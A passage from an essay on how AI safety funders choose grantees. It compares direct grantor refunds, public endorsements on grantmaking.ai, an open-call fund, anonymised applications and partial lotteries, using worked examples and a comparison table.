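Lightcone Commons has a similar direct grantor programme. Invited grantors can pay a project immediately instead of waiting for the next quarterly round. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later awards it money, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round rejects the project, the applicant keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget covers it. Habryka planned only limited use of direct grants in the first round, but hoped that most successful applicants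 in later rounds would get some money within a week or two.

Refunds reward grantors for backing projects that evaluators will also like. Suppose two grantors each have $100,000 and spend all of it every round. One chooses safe projects and gets 80 per cent back, while the other chooses unfamiliar ones and gets 20 per cent back. After two rounds the first has $64,000 left and the second has $4,000. Unless a funder tops up the second grantor's budget, the programme will gradually stop supporting the projects that most depend on a single grantor's enthusiasm.

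Lightcone Commons encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices later prove valuable, and to refund part of the cost of grants that almost succeeded in the round. This would help a grantor who backs an unfamiliar project if somebody checks what the projects achieved. The check has to come late enough for an unfamiliar direction to show results, which may be a year or more after the grantor has run out of money.

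### Endorsements that everyone can read

Most references are private, so each new funder has to ask for them again. The team behind grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects, wants funders and researchers to publish their opinions instead. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes profiles on which experienced reviewers name their favourite projects and explain why, while other users comment and endorse. A donor with $500,000 could quickly find projects that several people they trust consider excellent and short of money.

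A public endorsement helps an originator because it can bring one person's careful assessment to many donors. Public reviews also let unknown reviewers build a track record, and the team hopes some will become paid regrantors. A reviewer with unusual taste could show over time that their choices turned out well, which would help funders distinguish perceptive enthusiasts from mistaken ones.

The first test was a $1 million round in summer 2026, funded by the donor Anton Makiievskyi. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), it offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, including to individuals without a legal entity. The team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, so a stranger could earn a small grantmaking budget by writing thoughtful reviews. Reviewers accepted career changes and exploratory work, but wanted to judge those applications on the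 person's past work. Applicants therefore didn't need a sponsor, though the round was less open to those without a track record.

The three reviewers were Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, chief executive of MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated more than $1.5 million. Leech said he was looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas" among other things, which is encouraging for applicants with original ideas. Kidd has seen many newcomers and should be good at judging them, but he knows far more about former MATS fellows than about applicants who never attended. An applicant from outside MATS could do well with this panel but couldn't entirely avoid the fellowship's influence.

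One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favour names they recognised. Suppose three reviewers privately rate a project 2, 9 and 9, for an average of 6.7. If the critic posts first and the others move halfway towards that score, the published scores become 2, 5.5 and 5.5, and the average falls to 4.3. Early praise from a famous researcher could similarly raise a weak project's scores. The reader suggested collecting opinions privately before showing reviewers the discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding scores from reviewers but decided against it for that round.

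When a reader of its earlier post asked about other dangers, the team acknowledged that poor reviews could direct money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants might treat endorsements as a popularity contest. A popularity contest may especially disadvantage researchers with original ideas, because an unfamiliar project may get no comments at all, while one that extends a well-known agenda already has an audience that understands it.

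Decisions were due by 28 July 2026. The $900,000 not reserved for commenters would pay for 18 projects at the maximum grant size, or 180 at the minimum. No breakdown of recipients seems to be available yet, so it is unclear what share went to individuals or to unfamiliar work. Manifund, which handled the payments, says grantees must post public progress updates every quarter. If they do, outsiders can compare what reviewers wrote before each grant with what the grantee produced, which hardly anyone could do with the LTFF's private references.

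### An open call without an introduction

Anyone can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, without an introduction, and a small team decides on the applications. *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000, so a request for six months of pay for one person is well within its range.

The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and hopes that a few big successes will make up for them. That should make it more open to originators, as long as it doesn't judge its staff by how many grants disappoint.

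However, an applicant has few chances to find an enthusiast on so small a team. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked on AI in venture capital and finance. The fund also wanted its first new grantmaker to know the field well enough to have their own views. If neither of them understands a mathematical proposal, they will have to ask somebody who does, and may rely on the same established researchers as everyone else.

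The fund promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with figures on subject areas, grant sizes and results. The report would be more helpful if it also gave the number of grantees who were individuals and the number who had no previous connection to the team or its advisers. The fund's open application form doesn't show that strangers get funded, since the LTFF had one too and still mostly funded people from one social world.

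### Hiding names

Funders could also hide applicants' names and affiliations so that evaluators can't favour a friend or be swayed by a famous mentor. MATS already does this for part of its extension decision.

Hiding applicants' names would keep an originator from losing out to someone with better connections, but it wouldn't solve their main problem, which is that they might still lose to someone with a more familiar idea. In the medical school competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and still gave the most novel ones lower scores.

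Some people who propose projects would be worse off if evaluators didn't know who they were. Habryka backed Turner largely on Turner's record, and would have had much less reason to do so if the proposal had been anonymous. A funder who pays for a person's time can't sensibly ignore who the person is. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists "Who is involved?" as one of the application form's four required sections.

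One compromise is to have evaluators score the plan before they see the applicant's name, and again afterwards. They could still consider the applicant's history, but they would have to explain a large change in the score.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers discard weak proposals, may fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for exploratory research grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots between proposals that its reviewers can't distinguish by quality. The published procedures of the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons all use scores or rankings instead.

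Even when a lottery chooses grantees at random, references can affect an originator's chances by influencing who enters the draw. The earlier funder had a bar of 60, with precise references for mentors' students and vague ones for equally able originators. Suppose it instead enters everyone it rates at 55 or above in a draw and makes the same number of grants. If equal numbers of students and originators apply, each entrant has about a 36 per cent chance of a grant.

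| | Bar of 60 | Lottery above 55 |
|---|---|---|
| All students funded | 13% | 10% |
| All originators funded | 4% | 7% |
| Students of quality 70 funded | 93% | 35% |
| Originators of quality 70 funded | 20% | 21% |
| Average quality of everyone funded | 64 | 60 |

Originators as a group do much better under a lottery, but the best of them hardly gain. More of the best originators get into the draw than would have met the cutoff for funding, but most of them then lose the draw. The extra grants go mainly to less able originators, while excellent students lose most of their grants. A funder who wants breakthroughs would do better to find an evaluator who understands the unfamiliar work, because that evaluator, unlike a lottery, adds information.

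A lottery limited to applicants near the funding bar makes more sense. If two applicants score 2.88 and 2.91 and the bar is 2.9, the difference probably depends more on who scored them than on their work. Drawing lots between them would barely lower the quality of the funded work. Managers also wouldn't have to argue over close calls or, with nothing else to go on, use a slightly warmer reference as a tiebreaker.

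The draw would also produce better evidence about grantmaking than any of the LTFF's records can. Applicants who won and lost would differ only by chance, so a fund that followed both groups for two years could estimate what its grants had achieved. If the fund had saved everyone's references before the draw, it could also check whether, among the applicants who lost, those with stronger references did better work. Its own grants could not explain any difference, since none of these applicants had received one.
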